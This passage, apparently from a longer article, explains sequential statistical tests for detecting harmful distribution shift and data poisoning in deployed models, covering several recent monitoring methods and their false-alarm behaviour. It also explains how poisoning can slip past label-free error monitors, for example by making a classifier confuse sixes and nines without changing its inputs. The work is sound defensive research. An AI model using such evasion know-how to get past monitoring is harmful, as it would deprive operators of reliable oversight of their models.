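Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee holds however the data shift, but only if the loss is bounded and the data points are independent. The squared error in the one-parameter example is unbounded, so an operator could instead track the share of predictions that miss by more than 2, which the attack eventually raises from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent.

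The test also needs true labels, though they can arrive late. As with validation, they must come from a source the attacker can't influence.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits and tested whether its error had risen by 10 percentage points. They supplied images in batches of 50 and repeated each test 50 times. Clean images gave no sign of harm, and several kinds of distortion also proved harmless. Shifting the digits horizontally or vertically consistently triggered the alarm, though people could easily ignore that change. A test for any change in the data could have raised an alarm for the harmless distortions too.

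Averaging over the whole history can make the test slow. Suppose a classifier has a 10 per cent error rate for 1,000 examples and then jumps to 25 per cent. The average reaches 15 per cent only after another 500 examples, and the hypothesis remains true until then. After 10,000 clean examples, it would take another 5,000. The betting example instead tests whether the current error rate ever exceeds the limit, as does *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025). But while the error rate is 10 per cent, the operator's money shrinks by about 6 per cent per example. After 1,000 clean examples, the money would need about 1,900 more examples at the 25 per cent error rate to reach 20.

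To shorten such delays, an operator can start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them does. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a false alarm then becomes likely eventually, but the average time before it is guaranteed to be at least 1/δ steps. For an average of at least 1,000 steps, the operator would set δ to 0.001 in each test.

### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor a single, unchanging model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend the test to a model that updates itself on incoming data without labels. They replace the average risk of one model with the average risk of the successive versions, each on the data it meets at the time:

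(1/t) Σ R_k(model k) ≤ R₀(original model) + m

When trusted labels are available, this test is the closest match to online retraining. The operator should score each version on examples it has not trained on. Each version is always compared with the original model, so an attacker can't gradually shift the standard by spreading the damage over many updates. This is an advantage over BaFFLe, which judges each new model against recently accepted ones.

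Trusted labels are expensive, so several researchers have tried to do without them. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors from its inputs, then monitor the share of inputs with a high predicted error. The false alarm guarantee holds only if the second model wrongly flags no larger a share of inputs after deployment than on the original data. The researchers found only small violations of this condition in realistic tests.

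The error predictions don't have to be very accurate. Across thousands of artificial shifts on four data sets, the predictions explained about 10 to 26 per cent of the variation in the true errors. The method still detected 83 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. In a test on US census data, where the shifts came from real differences between states and years, it detected 48 per cent of harmful shifts with about 2 per cent false alarms.

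This approach has a serious weakness against poisoning, however, because it was designed to monitor a fixed model as its inputs change. Poisoning can change the model without affecting those inputs. If retraining on poisoned data makes a classifier confuse sixes and nines, the images look the same as before, so the second model's error predictions don't change. The operator would have to refit the second model on trusted labels after every update.

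Schirmer and colleagues instead use the classifier's own uncertainty, and recalibrate it on trusted, labelled data after each update. This accounts for changes in the model, but a poisoned model can still be confidently wrong on inputs unlike those in the calibration data. Such errors make the test less likely to detect the harm, though they do not break its guarantee against false alarms.

A few trusted labels can remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model guess the labels of a large sample and use a small labelled sample to correct the result. In its simplest form, the estimate is

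average loss with guessed labels on the large sample + average of (loss with true label − loss with guessed label) on the small one

If the guesses make the model look better than it is, the second term corrects for this on average. Good guesses reduce the noise. The false alarm guarantee holds even when the guesses are bad, though the test then takes longer.

In an image-classification experiment, the researchers used one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per time step. The true average risk passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 using the labelled images alone. A method without labels raised no alarm in the period tested. With a language model that answered questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with their method and step 530 with labelled data alone. The unlabelled data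 shortened the delay in both experiments, but most of it remained. The researchers allowed a false alarm rate of up to 25 per cent in most experiments, and a lower allowed rate would make detection slower.

### When an alarm doesn't mean an attack

These tests detect harm but don't identify its cause, so after an alarm the operator still has to rule out drift and faulty data. A lack of alarms doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the guarantee limits false alarms, not missed attacks.

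Some sequential tests are not designed to detect harm. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) studied a monitor that tests whether a stream is exchangeable, meaning that reordering its values would not change their joint probability. They used it to control a small model that continually corrected the output of forecasting systems. On five real data streams to which they had added no errors, the monitor raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs. If the streams had been exchangeable, its 5 per cent false-alarm limit would have implied about seven such runs at most.

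The same monitor raised an alarm in only one of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data, so the code wasn't the problem. But when the researchers ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The monitor's input was the errors of a model that was still learning, and those errors were not exchangeable even though nothing harmful had happened to the data. A test of whether risk has exceeded a tolerance is less prone to this problem, since ordinary learning should not push the risk above the limit. It still depends on its own assumptions, such as the independence of the labelled examples. If they arrive in groups of near-duplicates, they are not independent and the false alarm rate may exceed the guaranteed limit.

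The response to the alarms did more damage than the alarms themselves. Each alarm made the correcting model adapt faster and partly reset what it had learned. On one weather stream, this raised one forecasting system's final average error from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With two other systems, the error grew so large that the researchers' safety limit ended all six runs. Han and Qu recommend testing any such monitor on clean data, exactly as it will run. An operator should also check what the automatic response does after a false alarm, especially if it retrains the model on recent data that may contain poison.
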